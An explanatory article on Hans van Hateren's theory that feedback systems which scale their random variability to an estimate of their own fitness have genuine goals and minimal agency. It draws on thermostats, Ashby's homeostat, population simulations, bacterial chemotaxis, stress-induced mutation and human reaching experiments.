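# Whether simple self-monitoring feedback systems are agents with goals

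## The question and the systems it concerns

A self-monitoring system estimates how well it is doing and adjusts the variability of its behaviour accordingly. The worse it is doing, the more it changes its behaviour at random. An engineer can build one from a few simple parts, and the biophysicist Hans van Hateren has argued since 2013 that every living organism contains something like this. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013), he argues that this feedback loop gives organisms genuine goals, a form of agency and some freedom of behaviour, whereas Darwinian evolution without the loop produces only the appearance of goals. Whether he is right depends partly on biology and partly on what it takes to have a goal or to act, which philosophers dispute.

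### Negative feedback

A room thermostat is a simple example of a feedback loop. Someone turns the dial to 20 °C, the set point, and the device keeps the room near that temperature. A sensor measures the air temperature, the thermostat compares the reading with the set point, and a switch turns the boiler on or off according to the result. In older models all this is mechanical. The sensor is a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, and turning the dial moves the contact that the strip has to touch. If the switch is built to close at 19.5 °C and open at 20.5 °C, and an open window cools the air to 19.5 °C, the switch closes and the boiler runs until the air reaches 20.5 °C.

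This is feedback because the air the boiler warms affects the sensor, which changes what the boiler does next. It is negative feedback because a deviation from the set point causes a change that reduces the deviation. Positive feedback increases the deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

The thermostat's rule stays the same regardless of past events. The direction of its error also determines the correction, so the device turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without any trial and error.

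### Three grades of system

Fixed-rule correction of this sort is also common in living things. An organism that detects poor conditions may move elsewhere or switch to another nutrient. In *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, van Hateren (2017) classes most such responses as conventional control, the kind engineers put into robots.

A fixed rule fails when the rule is wrong. Suppose an electrician has wired the thermostat backwards, so that the boiler runs when the room is warm and stops when it is cold. The device then keeps driving the room away from 20 °C. An extra component could correct this by tossing a coin whenever the temperature has stayed outside the range from 15 to 25 °C for an hour, and setting the wiring according to the result. The component has no information about which wiring is right, but it tosses again every hour until the right wiring comes up, provided that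 wiring then brings the room back into range within the hour. The chance of finding the right wiring within five tosses is 31 in 32. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, in the late 1940s.

A more refined controller would have no threshold. It might have a dozen adjustable settings, such as the power of the boiler and the delay before it fires, and a running score, which is the room's average distance from 20 °C over the past hour. Every hour it shifts each setting by a random amount, up or down with equal chance. The score determines how large the shifts are likely to be, so they are tiny when the room is half a degree off and large when it is eight degrees off. The settings therefore leave bad regions quickly and stay longer in good ones, although no single shift is biased towards the good ones.

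The running score is a performance estimate, an internal measure of how well a system is doing. The coin-tossing thermostat has the simplest possible one, with only two values (acceptable and not acceptable). Both devices are therefore self-monitoring systems. The ordinary thermostat is not, even though it measures an error, because the error determines which way it responds but not how much randomness goes into the response.

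The randomness is scaled because a constant amount is hard to get right. Van Hateren (2020) points out in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* that an organism that changes too slowly cannot keep up with its surroundings, while one that changes too fast overshoots them and ends up in forms that work badly. An organism can also combine random change with fixed rules. In *A theory of consciousness*, van Hateren (2019) describes inherited and learned responses as handling problems that have come up before, while random change operates on top of them to deal with problems for which the organism has no ready answer.

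### Variance and fitness

Variance is an exact measure of variability. The variance of a set of changes is the average of their squared distances from their average. If one of the controller's settings shifts by −1, +1, −1 and +1 in four successive hours, the average shift is 0 and the variance is 1. Shifts of −6, +6, −6 and +6 also average 0, but their variance is 36. Shifts of +4, +6, +4 and +6 have a variance of only 1, but they average +5, so the setting climbs steadily.

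Self-monitoring, in the sense that matters here, acts on the variance and leaves the average at zero. The same holds in the model that van Hateren built: the performance estimate controls only the spread of the random changes, since an organism that cannot foresee what a change will do has no grounds for preferring one direction. (His equations use the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance: 1 and 6 for the first two sets of shifts.)

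A person decides what counts as doing well for the heating controller. For organisms, van Hateren's standard is fitness, which has several meanings in biology. He uses it to mean an individual organism's expected rate of reproduction at a given moment. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* (van Hateren, 2015) describes this as the expected number of offspring per unit of time. Survival counts towards fitness, since fitness drops to zero at death. Fitness also falls when food runs short or disease strikes, and may recover afterwards. A population grows exponentially when fitness is above the level at which births balance deaths, and shrinks when it is below that level.

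Fitness is a tendency, so it depends on the expected number of offspring rather than the actual number. Two equally healthy rabbits in the same meadow have the same fitness this morning, even if a hawk takes one at noon and the other goes on to have thirty offspring.

An organism cannot measure its own fitness directly, because fitness depends on many things it never senses, but it might be able to estimate it. A bacterium that senses a lack of nutrients could register this as a fall in its prospects, and van Hateren supposes that many such signals combine into one overall estimate. He compares the relation between estimate and fitness to that between a thermometer's reading and the temperature. The two are different things that should roughly agree, though the thermometer may be inaccurate. The existence of such an estimator is a conjecture, which van Hateren says he infers from theory without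 direct empirical evidence.

### Self-monitoring without self-awareness

The "self" in "self-monitoring" means only that the system monitors its own performance, not that it contains an inner observer. The word "estimate" can also wrongly suggest a mind. Van Hateren uses it as statisticians do, for the output of a procedure that approximates some quantity, and he writes that the process producing the fitness estimate requires no mind. He compares the estimate to colour vision, which evolved without giving any animal a knowledge of electromagnetism. He also doubts that any single molecule or nerve cell carries the estimate. In a bacterium, it would exist only implicitly, spread over the chemistry of the cell.

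Self-awareness involves much more than simple self-monitoring. A person who realises that she is doing badly has some conception of herself and recognises that the trouble is hers. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, is different from both. A student finishes a chapter, judges that she will not remember it, and reads it again. Her judgement is about a mental state, her own memory, and she can state it as her reason for rereading. The bacterium's estimate, if it has one, concerns things such as nutrients and toxins, and its only effect is to raise or lower the amount of random change.

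Van Hateren proposes that consciousness arises when an individual prepares to communicate parts of the fitness estimate. In this theory, the estimate itself is made at an earlier, nonconscious stage.

### Four questions in one

To ask whether such systems are agents with goals is to ask at least four things.

1. Does the system have a goal? That is, does it tend to reach or keep some end state from many starting points and despite disturbance, together with whatever else having a goal may take?
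2. Is the goal its own, or does it merely reflect the purpose of someone who designed or observes the system?
3. Does the system act, or do things just happen in it?
4. Is it in any degree free, in that its behaviour is neither fixed in advance nor merely random and is partly under its own control?

A system can have a goal and act on it even when it is unclear whether the goal is its own. The philosopher Luca Ferrero uses the example of a dog chasing someone. Suppose that a police officer trained the dog and sent it after a runner. The dog has a goal by most standards, since it turns when the runner turns and goes round a fence that blocks its way. It also acts, since it runs without anyone dragging it. But the goal could be the officer's or the dog's. The officer picked the target, and the dog would have stayed where it was without the command, yet the dog is visibly keen. One can give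 either answer and still hold that the chase has a goal.

In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero writes that the traditional questions about free will seem appropriate only for what he calls full-blooded agency, the human kind, which includes long-term planning, knowledge of what one is doing and why, and answerability to others. He writes that the dog may have reasons for the chase but is not aware of them as reasons, so it makes no sense to ask it for a justification or to hold it to account. Van Hateren finds a limited freedom in organisms far simpler than dogs, though the two may not mean the same thing by the word.

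The question about acting is hard to pin down because "agency" has both very broad and very narrow senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a sense so broad that any two things in causal contact act on each other. Ferrero gives the examples of the sun causing sunburn and vinegar curdling milk. Philosophers have usually used the term more narrowly, for intentional action, which the standard theory explains by the agent's mental states. Minimal agency is supposed to fall between the two, as the simplest capacity that deserves to be called acting, and one that can exist without thought or intention.

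In *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents*, van Hateren (2015) accepts that any behaviour a system generates internally is agency in a wide sense. For agency in his narrow sense, the behaviour must come from the self-monitoring loop, and the system must have an intrinsic overall goal, namely a high estimate of its own fitness. An argument that a system lacks this goal is therefore also an argument that it lacks agency in this narrow sense. Someone who defines agency differently could reject his account of goals and still agree that bacteria act.

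### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the debate goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed understanding purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Biologists and philosophers argued for much of the mid-century about what the apparent goal-directedness of living things consists of. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha treats that argument as the first of three separate contexts in which goals come up in biology. Another is the debate over whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour.

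Philosophers of action mostly started with adult humans who do things for reasons. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. *Why people are atypical agents* proposes, more radically, that philosophers should treat insects and other simple feedback-governed systems as the prototypical agents, and people as agents only by extension, much like countries and corporations.

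Van Hateren came to the subject from outside philosophy. His work, as listed in *Publications by Hans van Hateren*, begins in the 1980s with the optics of insect eyes and turns to life, agency and consciousness only in 2013. His chapter "Minimal agency" appeared in 2022 in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, edited by Ferrero. It opens the part on kinds of agency, ahead of chapters on animal, intentional and rational agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2009 for a unified system that regulates its exchanges with its environment according to a norm of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tied that norm to metabolism, the chemical processes by which an organism maintains itself. Like van Hateren, they counted bacteria as minimal agents, but their definition did not include controlled randomness.

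## How an estimate of one's own performance can control variability

A system can spend most of its time in a good state without aiming at it. For example, a machine might have two settings, one good and one bad, and at each step switch with probability 0.1 if it is in the good setting and 0.6 if it is in the bad one. On average it would stay in the good setting for 10 steps and in the bad one for about 1.7, so in the long run it would spend 6/7 of its time in the good setting. If the two probabilities were equal, it would spend half its time in each.

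With only two settings, every switch out of the bad one leads to the good one, so the machine could appear to be aiming for it. Suppose instead that a machine has ten settings, only one of them good, and that each jump is equally likely to land on any of the other nine. The probability of jumping is again 0.1 from the good setting and 0.6 from a bad one. Eight out of nine jumps from a bad setting now lead to another bad setting, but the machine still spends 40% of its time in the good one, compared with 10% if it left every setting equally often. It needs a performance estimate to register whether the current setting is good or bad, but no information about where the good setting is.

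Van Hateren simulated a similar effect in a population of organisms whose hereditary types lie along a line. At every fourth type, the organisms were slightly larger and their offspring mutated with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5. The offspring of all other types mutated with a spread of 3.5. Size did not affect fitness, and mutations did not favour either direction. The population still accumulated at every fourth type, because lines of descent left those types more slowly than the others. This happens with any property that controls the spread, even one that has no effect on fitness.

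In *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence*, van Hateren (2021) compares the effect to ink in water with warm and cold zones, where the particles leave the warm zones faster and so gather in the cold ones. But particles do not always gather where they move slowly. *Drift without flux* reports an experiment on micrometre-sized particles between two nearly parallel walls, where the speed of diffusion varied with the width of the gap. Individual particles drifted towards the region of faster diffusion, yet there was no net flow.

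*Stochastic search with space-dependent diffusivity* (2026) describes mathematically how a random walker's likely location depends on the rule that sets the size of its steps. If the size of each step depends on conditions where the step begins, and the steps have no preferred direction, the walker is more likely to be in places where it moves slowly. Under a different rule, an additional drift towards the fast regions cancels this effect exactly, and the walker is equally likely to be anywhere. Van Hateren's organisms satisfy the condition for accumulating where movement is slow, since the parent's fitness sets the spread of mutations before the offspring mutates.

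### A population in a changing environment

Van Hateren's main model adds reproduction and a changing environment. A single number, *h*, stands for everything an organism inherits, and another, *E*, stands for what the environment currently favours. In *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, van Hateren (2015) suggests thinking of *h* as inherited body weight and *E* as the weight that suits present conditions. *E* varies unpredictably, with large slow swings and smaller quick ones. The mechanism depends on the slow swings, because they make it likely that a type doing well now will still do well when its offspring grow up.

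Fitness, measured here as expected offspring per lifetime, depends on how well an organism matches the environment and on how crowded the environment is:

$$f = 3 \, e^{-(h-E)^2/50} \, e^{-N/10000}$$

*N* is the total number of organisms. In an almost empty environment, an organism has a fitness of 3 if it matches *E* perfectly, 1.8 if it is 5 units away, and 0.4 if it is 10 units away. Crowding lowers all three values by the same factor. With about 11,000 organisms present, even a perfectly matched one only just replaces itself.

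The number of organisms of each type, *n*, then changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dn}{dt} = \Lambda * (f n) - n$$

where τ is the typical lifetime, set to 100 time steps. The last term is the loss through death, and *fn* is the births. The symbol Λ∗ stands for mutation: it spreads the births over neighbouring types according to a bell curve centred on the parent's type. The standard deviation of that curve, λ, is the spread of the mutations.

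In van Hateren's model of ordinary Darwinian evolution, λ is constant. He found that a value of about 2 was close to the best compromise between changing too slowly and too fast for this environment.

He then let each organism's estimate of its own fitness set the spread:

$$\lambda = 2.0 \times \frac{1.8}{\hat{f} + 0.1} = \frac{3.6}{\hat{f} + 0.1}$$

The hat on *f* distinguishes estimated fitness from actual fitness. At an estimated fitness of 1.7, the spread is 3.6/1.8 = 2, the same as the near-optimal constant. At 2.3 it falls to about 1.5. At 0.2 it is 3.6/0.3 = 12, more than twice the distance at which a mismatch starts to seriously harm an organism. The 0.1 in the denominator keeps the spread from growing without limit as estimated fitness approaches zero. Van Hateren chose the formula because it worked well in trials, and he did not search for the best one.

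This creates a feedback loop across generations. A parent's estimate sets the spread of its offspring's mutations. Each offspring's mutation affects its fitness and therefore its own estimate, which sets the spread for the next generation. The mutations are random, but their spread depends on how the lineage has fared so far.

### Why many bad changes can be worth a rare good one

An organism facing a new problem has some information about how much to change, even though it cannot know which way. Van Hateren sums up the rule for organisms in trouble with the proverb that desperate times call for desperate measures. An organism that is doing badly will probably leave no descendants if it stays as it is, so it risks little by changing, whereas one that is doing well has much to lose from a large change.

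With the model's own numbers, a larger spread of mutations can make a poorly matched organism's offspring much more likely to succeed. Suppose crowding has lowered the fitness of a perfectly matched organism to 1.8. An organism with a fitness of 0.2 is then about 10.5 units away from *E*. Its offspring can more than replace themselves only if they come within about 5.4 units of *E*, which takes a mutation of between 5.1 and 15.9 units in the right direction. The chance of this is about 0.6% with a spread of 2 and about 24% with a spread of 12. However, with the larger spread, slightly more than half of the offspring end up further from *E* than their parent, many of them much further.

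A success rate far below 24% could still be enough, because successful types multiply. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (van Hateren, 2014) states that the numbers of a type that does not mutate change in proportion to $e^{(f-1)t/\tau}$. A hundred organisms with a fitness of 0.7 would therefore dwindle to about five in ten lifetimes. Suppose instead that mutation made 99 of them worse, with a fitness of 0.5, and one better, with a fitness of 1.5. After ten lifetimes, the 99 would have shrunk to less than one organism on average, while the better one would have about 148 descendants. This calculation ignores later mutations, further crowding and changes in the environment. One success can outweigh many failures because a failing type can lose only the organisms it has, while a successful type can keep growing until resources run short.

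Reproduction and controlled randomness therefore both favor types with high fitness. Organisms with high fitness multiply, and their lines of descent also stay near the types that gave them high fitness. Staying near those types benefits reproduction only if the estimate is roughly right. If the spread depended on body size, as in the earlier simulation, lines of descent would stay near certain sizes with no benefit to reproduction.

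Work on mutation rates outside van Hateren's theory also supports an inverse relation between fitness and variability. *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (2012) develops a general theory of the best mutation rate for DNA sequences and applies it to 115 complete sets of scores for how strongly proteins bind to DNA. The best rate generally rises as fitness falls. It rises more steeply when the landscape is rugged, meaning that sequences closer to the best one are less reliably better. These results leave open whether organisms adjust their mutation rates this way.

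### A hundred competitions

To find out whether the controlled spread would survive natural selection, van Hateren ran 100 competitions between two populations that started at equal size. The formula above set the spread in one population, while the other had a constant spread, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 across competitions. The two populations shared the same environment and resources, so growth in either lowered the fitness of both. He compared their sizes after 300 and 600 lifetimes.

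The population with the controlled spread did better in every competition. Its advantage fluctuated as the environment changed, but the rival population gradually declined towards extinction. The constant spreads tested included the near-optimal value of 2, so a badly chosen rival cannot explain the result. A constant spread is a fixed compromise between following the environment and keeping what works, while a controlled spread can be small when conditions are good and large when they are bad.

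Each rival, however, drew all its mutations from a single bell curve. A population whose mutations were mostly small but occasionally very large, whatever the parent's fitness, would also produce some mutants that could rescue it in bad times. The competitions do not show how much of the formula's advantage such a population would share. They also began with the formula in place, so they show that it can spread once it exists, but not how it would first arise. Van Hateren argues in his 2021 paper that even a weak version would be beneficial. If so, the estimate and its control over variability could improve together, since each makes the other more useful.

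### Behaviour within a lifetime

Heredity changes too slowly to adjust to conditions that last only a week. Van Hateren therefore added a second number, *b*, for behaviour, by which he means any change an organism undergoes during its life, including changes inside its cells. Fitness now depends on the distance between *h* + *b* and *E*. In the body weight example, an animal that inherits a tendency to be too heavy for present conditions can compensate by eating less.

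A typical behaviour lasts 4 time steps, compared with 100 for a lifetime. Its spread is given by the earlier formula divided by four, 0.9/(*f̂* + 0.1), so an estimated fitness of 1.7 gives a spread of 0.5, and 0.2 gives a spread of 3. Behaviour can shift an organism by at most 10 units in either direction. Van Hateren chose this limit so that heredity and behaviour would both matter, since behaviour has little effect on fitness if the range is very small, but does all the adapting if the range is very large, and heredity then hardly changes.

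He again ran 100 competitions. In each, both populations had a controlled spread of mutations, but only one had a controlled spread of behaviour. Its rival had a constant behavioural spread between 0.01 and 0.6. The population with controlled behaviour was ahead in every case after both 30 and 60 lifetimes. Rivals with the lowest constant spreads hardly adapted their behaviour, so the results also suggest that being able to vary behaviour is an advantage in itself, as long as the drawbacks are not too large.

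An animal benefits from a successful behaviour by keeping it for longer, as the machine with two settings kept the good one. The behaviour does not multiply inside the animal the way a successful type multiplies in a population. Since fitness is an expected rate of reproduction, spending more time with high fitness means more expected offspring.

The simulations model only the random changes and leave out the inherited and learned responses that come first. One can read *E* as the part of the problem that those responses leave unsolved.

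### Trying out options internally

A mistake during random search can kill an organism. Organisms with advanced nervous systems may be able to avoid some of this risk by simulating a behaviour before performing it, and van Hateren's third version of the model adds this ability. The random changes now apply to plans, and the organism estimates the fitness each plan would bring. The lower the estimate, the faster the plan changes, by the same formula as for behaviour.

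In this model, planning is faster than acting: a plan typically lasts one time step and a behaviour four. The nervous system can also work on many plans at once. Behaviour follows the changing collection of plans with a delay, so by the time the animal acts, better plans have mostly replaced poor ones. The animal has no separate stage for comparing all the options and picking the best, so it can still act on a poor plan, but it does so less often.

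In another 100 competitions, populations that controlled the spread of their plans did better after 20 and 40 lifetimes than populations with a constant spread. Van Hateren called the previous version's behaviour merely goal-directed, but he calls this behaviour purposeful because the organism evaluates the consequences of an action in advance. In the simulations this evaluation is always correct, since the organism's estimate equals the fitness the plan would actually bring. An animal working from memory and incomplete information would often misjudge its plans, so thorough planning would help it less.

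### Likelihood ratios

The competitions show that controlled variability is an advantage. To show that it also has a detectable effect on the history of a lineage, even though every mutation is random, van Hateren simulated individual organisms. Each one has a random number of offspring, with an average equal to its fitness. An organism with a fitness of 0.2, for example, has no offspring about 82% of the time. Each offspring's type differs from its parent's by a random amount, Δ*h*, drawn from a bell curve whose spread is set by the parent's estimate.

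The test compares two explanations of these changes, one in which the spread varied with estimated fitness and one in which it was constant. The likelihood ratio of a change is its probability density under the first explanation divided by its density under the second. A ratio of 100 strongly favours the first explanation, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The ratio for a whole line of descent is the product of the ratios of its steps, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

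Let λ₀ be the constant spread and λᵢ the controlled spread at step *i*. For bell curves, the natural logarithm of the ratio for one step is

$$\ln\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_i} + \frac{(\Delta h)^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_0^2} - \frac{1}{\lambda_i^2}\right)$$

If the controlled spread really produced the change, the average value of (Δ*h*)² is λᵢ². Substituting this gives the average contribution of the step:

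$$\ln\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_i} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda_i^2}{2\lambda_0^2}$$

The result is zero when the two spreads are equal and positive when they differ. If the constant spread is 2, a step in bad times, with a controlled spread of 12, contributes −1.79 − 0.5 + 18, or about 15.7. That corresponds to a ratio of more than six million. A step in good times, with a controlled spread of 1.5, contributes 0.29 − 0.5 + 0.28, or about 0.07. It would take over 200 such steps to match the evidence from one step in bad times.

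These are averages, so a single step can mislead. Even with a spread of 12, about a quarter of the changes are smaller than 3.8 units, and changes that small fit the constant spread of 2 better. Over many steps, these chance variations average out and the total rises.

The constant spread chosen for comparison strongly affects both the total evidence and how much of it comes from bad times. Van Hateren looked for the constant that gave the lowest average ratio at the end of the simulation, which is the fairest choice because it gives the competing explanation its best chance. By the formula, the expected total is lowest when λ₀² equals the average of the λᵢ². Suppose a line of descent has nine good steps at a spread of 1.5 and one bad step at 12. Against a constant spread of 2, which suits the good steps, the expected total is 16.3, nearly all of it from the bad step. The constant that gives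 the lowest total is about 4.1, a compromise between the good and bad steps, and it reduces the total to 7.9. The bad step then contributes 2.8 and each good step about 0.6, so the nine good steps together provide more of the evidence than the bad one.

Even with the tougher comparison, the ratios in van Hateren's simulations typically rose to high values, and they rose faster when fitness was low. Sequences of behaviour showed the same pattern, both with and without planning. He concludes that the fitness estimate partly causes the path a line of descent takes, and he calls this mixture of chance and control active causation. In describing the results, he makes the stronger claim that the estimate gradually comes to determine the paths almost completely.

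The ratios do not support that stronger wording. A high ratio shows that a constant spread explains the sizes of the changes badly, but the direction of each change remains as unpredictable as a coin toss. The spread also need not follow fitness to produce a high ratio. If the outside temperature controlled the spread of an organism's mutations, comparing temperature control with a constant spread would produce rising ratios too. So the test can detect control over variability, but showing that this control gives the organism a goal would take a separate argument.

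### Whether organisms contain such an estimator

In the main simulations, the estimate equals true fitness exactly. This is a modest assumption for the simulated organisms, which would only need to register their own type, sense *E* and crowding, and apply a short formula. A real organism would have to predict its own physiology, its surroundings and the behaviour of other organisms, all of which keep changing. Van Hateren expects real organisms to estimate their fitness using evolved rules of thumb.

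He tested the effect of errors in separate runs. In some, the organisms overestimated or underestimated the maximum fitness by 10%, or misjudged by 10% how quickly fitness falls with distance from *E*. In others, they misjudged that distance by one unit. The results resembled those of the main runs, but these errors are small and constant. An organism with a fitness of 0.2 that overestimates it by 10% uses a spread of 11.25 instead of 12, which hardly matters. An estimate that lagged behind events, or missed a whole class of dangers such as infections, would be a harder test.

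The estimator also uses no energy in the model, whereas real sensors and nerve cells do. Van Hateren acknowledges that an organism would have to weigh the benefit of a better estimate against the resources needed to make it.

A more serious simplification is that everything varies along a single line, so half of all changes go in the right direction. Suppose instead that ten traits had to match the environment, and fitness fell with the overall distance as before. If each trait varied with a spread of 12, the organism in the earlier example would have less than one chance in ten million of producing an offspring that does better than replace itself, compared with 24% for a single trait. Smaller changes to each trait would improve the odds, and so would varying only the traits likely to be at fault. Van Hateren similarly argues that real organisms should not vary everything equally. He thinks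 it would be extremely hard to work out from first principles which traits to vary and by how much, but sees no reason evolution could not find a workable solution.

He describes the model as a toy meant to prove that the mechanism can work. That real organisms have such an estimator is still a working hypothesis, although he says in the 2021 paper that ordinary physiology could produce one. The most direct support he cites is that cells under stress mutate more. For the brain, he points to large regions that evaluate what is good or bad for the animal, and to evidence that expected reward affects how neural circuits adjust. He expects that at least some of these systems also control variability, increasing it when things are going badly.

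Such findings could support the hypothesis without establishing it. A cell that mutates more when it starves might be responding only to a starvation signal, whereas van Hateren's theory requires an overall estimate that controls how much the organism varies. One could look for such an estimate by changing two unrelated conditions at once, such as adding a mild toxin while supplying extra food. If the estimate exists, the extra food should partly offset the toxin's effect on variability. Separate signals for food and toxins would not produce that pattern unless they interacted in some other way.

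## Machines, bacteria and people that vary their behaviour with success

No one has found the overall fitness estimate that van Hateren's theory requires, but several real systems link the amount of random change to a narrower measure of success. They differ in what they measure, what they vary and sometimes in whether success increases or reduces the random change.

### The homeostat

Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. As Ashby explains in *Design for a Brain* (1952), each unit sent the others a current proportional to its own magnet's deviation from the centre. These currents moved the other magnets, which changed the currents those units sent. Each connection had a strength and a polarity, which determined whether a deviation in one unit pushed another the same way or the opposite way. Depending on these settings, the four magnets either returned to the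 centre after a push or swung away from it faster and faster.

When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch changed that unit's settings at regular intervals until the magnet came back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers.

In one test he used a single unit whose output fed back into itself. He reversed the connection, so that the current drove the magnet away from the centre instead of back to it. The magnet passed the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches stepped until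 they reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again.

The homeostat's performance estimate has only two values, inside the limit and outside it. Its changes are random only in the sense that their order is unrelated to the fault they correct. Ashby drew the random numbers once, before he built the machine, and he points out that the positions of the magnets and switches together determine everything that happens next.

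Blind switching is practical when only a few things have to be right at once. If the machine is stable only when all 20 of its connections are right, and each has an even chance of being right, it would need about 12 days on average to become stable at one try per second. With 40 connections it would need about 35,000 years.

Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way, and his first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains into its feeding current, *Stentor* at first carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the current, and contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If it met the grains again on coming out, it contracted at once, and eventually it broke loose and swam away. Like the homeostat's settings, its behaviour kept changing for as long as the trouble lasted. But Jennings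 found that the reactions usually came in the same order, from mild to drastic, so *Stentor* seems to have been working through a fixed series of responses rather than searching at random.

### Woodlice

Woodlice dry out quickly in dry air. In the 1930s the zoologist D. L. Gunn put them in chambers that were damp at one end and dry at the other. They collected at the damp end, mainly because they kept walking in dry air and tended to stop in damp air. If a woodlouse walks all the time in the dry half of a chamber but only a fifth of the time in the damp half, it takes five times as long to cover the same ground in the damp half, and in the long run it spends 5/6 of its time there.

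Varying behaviour more in bad conditions helps only if the right aspect of behaviour varies. A woodlouse that walked at a constant speed but turned more often in dry air would spend as much time in the dry half as in the damp half. It would take longer to leave the dry half, because it would keep doubling back, but on coming in from the damp half it would also be more likely to turn round and go out again. These two effects cancel.

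The tendency of woodlice to move more in dry air is easy to observe, but experiments on groups can exaggerate the effect of humidity because woodlice also gather around one another. A woodlouse registers dryness, or perhaps its own loss of water, which is only one of many things that matter a great deal to its survival.

### Runs and tumbles

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by changing how often it turns. This works because its turning depends on whether conditions are improving, which it detects by comparing them over time.

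An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and the cell runs in a fairly straight line. When one or more of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new, largely random direction. In 1972 the biophysicists Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope. In a uniform liquid, a run lasted 0.86 seconds on average and a tumble 0.14 seconds. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres per second, and each new direction differed from the previous one by 68° on average.

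When the cells swam towards a higher concentration of an amino acid that attracts them, their runs became longer. When they swam away from it, their runs were about as long as in a uniform liquid. This one-sided response is still enough to move a cell towards food. If a cell could swim only up or down a gradient, and its runs lasted 1.2 seconds on the way up and 0.86 seconds on the way down, it would move about 5 micrometres up the gradient with each pair of runs, or roughly 2 micrometres per second. So in these conditions *E. coli* mostly varies its behaviour less when things improve, rather than more when they get worse, although a sudden large drop in concentration does make bacteria tumble more often.

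Berg, Jeffrey Segall and Steven Block later measured this comparison. In 1986 they reported that a cell compares the concentration over the past second with the concentration over the three seconds before that. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules turn a cell well off course within about ten seconds, so older measurements would come from when it was travelling in a different direction.

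An *E. coli* cell's performance estimate is thus a rate of improvement. After some time in a richer but uniform liquid, the cell goes back to tumbling about as often as before. In van Hateren's model, the level of fitness sets the variability. An organism in a bad but steadily improving situation would therefore still vary a great deal under his model, whereas an *E. coli* cell would mostly keep going straight.

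Of the examples from living things, the bacterium *E. coli* has the best evidence, because biologists have measured the behaviour of single cells and traced the signal from the receptors to the motors that turn the filaments. But the cell's estimate of how well it is doing is narrow. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, so the receptors for these chemicals respond to the substance and not to the benefit it brings. Another receptor, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's energy metabolism, which is closer to a general measure of how the cell is doing.

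### Mutation under stress

Van Hateren bases his model of heredity on the finding that cells mutate more when they lack nutrients or encounter toxins. He distinguishes this from natural selection making fast-mutating strains more common, which raises the population's average mutation rate without any cell adjusting its own rate.

A long dispute about such mutations began in 1988, when John Cairns and colleagues reported experiments on *E. coli* that could not digest lactose. On plates where lactose was the main food, mutants able to digest it kept appearing for days. Cairns suggested that cells might produce the mutations they needed. Researchers later found extra mutations in unrelated genes, which counts against his suggestion and fits random variation better.

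It is also hard to establish how much the mutation rate rises. In 2003 Ivana Bjedov and colleagues studied 787 strains of *E. coli* from around the world. They compared one-day-old and seven-day-old colonies by counting cells that had mutated to become resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin. The frequency of resistant cells rose about sevenfold on average. In 2008 Wrande, Roth and Hughes argued that resistant mutants had outgrown their neighbours in the ageing colonies, which would raise their frequency even if the mutation rate stayed the same.

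Even if the sevenfold rise in mutations is real, it is modest compared with the change in van Hateren's model. If each mutation has an independent effect of similar size, seven times as many mutations give seven times the variance, and so about 2.6 times the spread. In the model, the spread increases sixfold when fitness falls from 1.7 to 0.2.

If stress does raise the mutation rate, the extra mutations could still be a by-product. Damaged DNA blocks the enzymes that normally copy it. Stressed *E. coli* cells make other enzymes that can copy past the damage but make more mistakes, so the mutations may just be a side effect of surviving. Repairing DNA also takes energy and materials that a starving cell lacks. However, the proteins that switch on the cell's general stress response also promote error-prone copying, which suggests that the cell is regulating its mutation rate rather than just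 breaking down. In computer models, lineages that mutate more only under stress can outcompete lineages with a constant rate.

Bjedov and colleagues thought both explanations possible. The two explanations are compatible, since natural selection could preserve a by-product because it produces useful mutations. A by-product would still link variability to stress in the way van Hateren's argument requires, but it would be much weaker evidence that organisms evolved an estimate of their fitness in order to control how much they vary.

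### Reaching for a hidden target

Researchers who study people can set the rate of success themselves. In *Reward-dependent modulation of movement variability*, Pekny, Izawa and Shadmehr (2015) had people reach towards a hidden target and told them only whether each attempt had succeeded. People's reaches varied more from one attempt to the next as reward became less likely, and changed most straight after a failure. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs a group of structures deep in the brain called the basal ganglia, varied their reaches about as much as healthy people after a success, but their variability increased less when rewards became rare. *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait* later reported that patients explored less than other people of their age when they learned only whether they had succeeded, but found no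 such difference when they received feedback about their errors.

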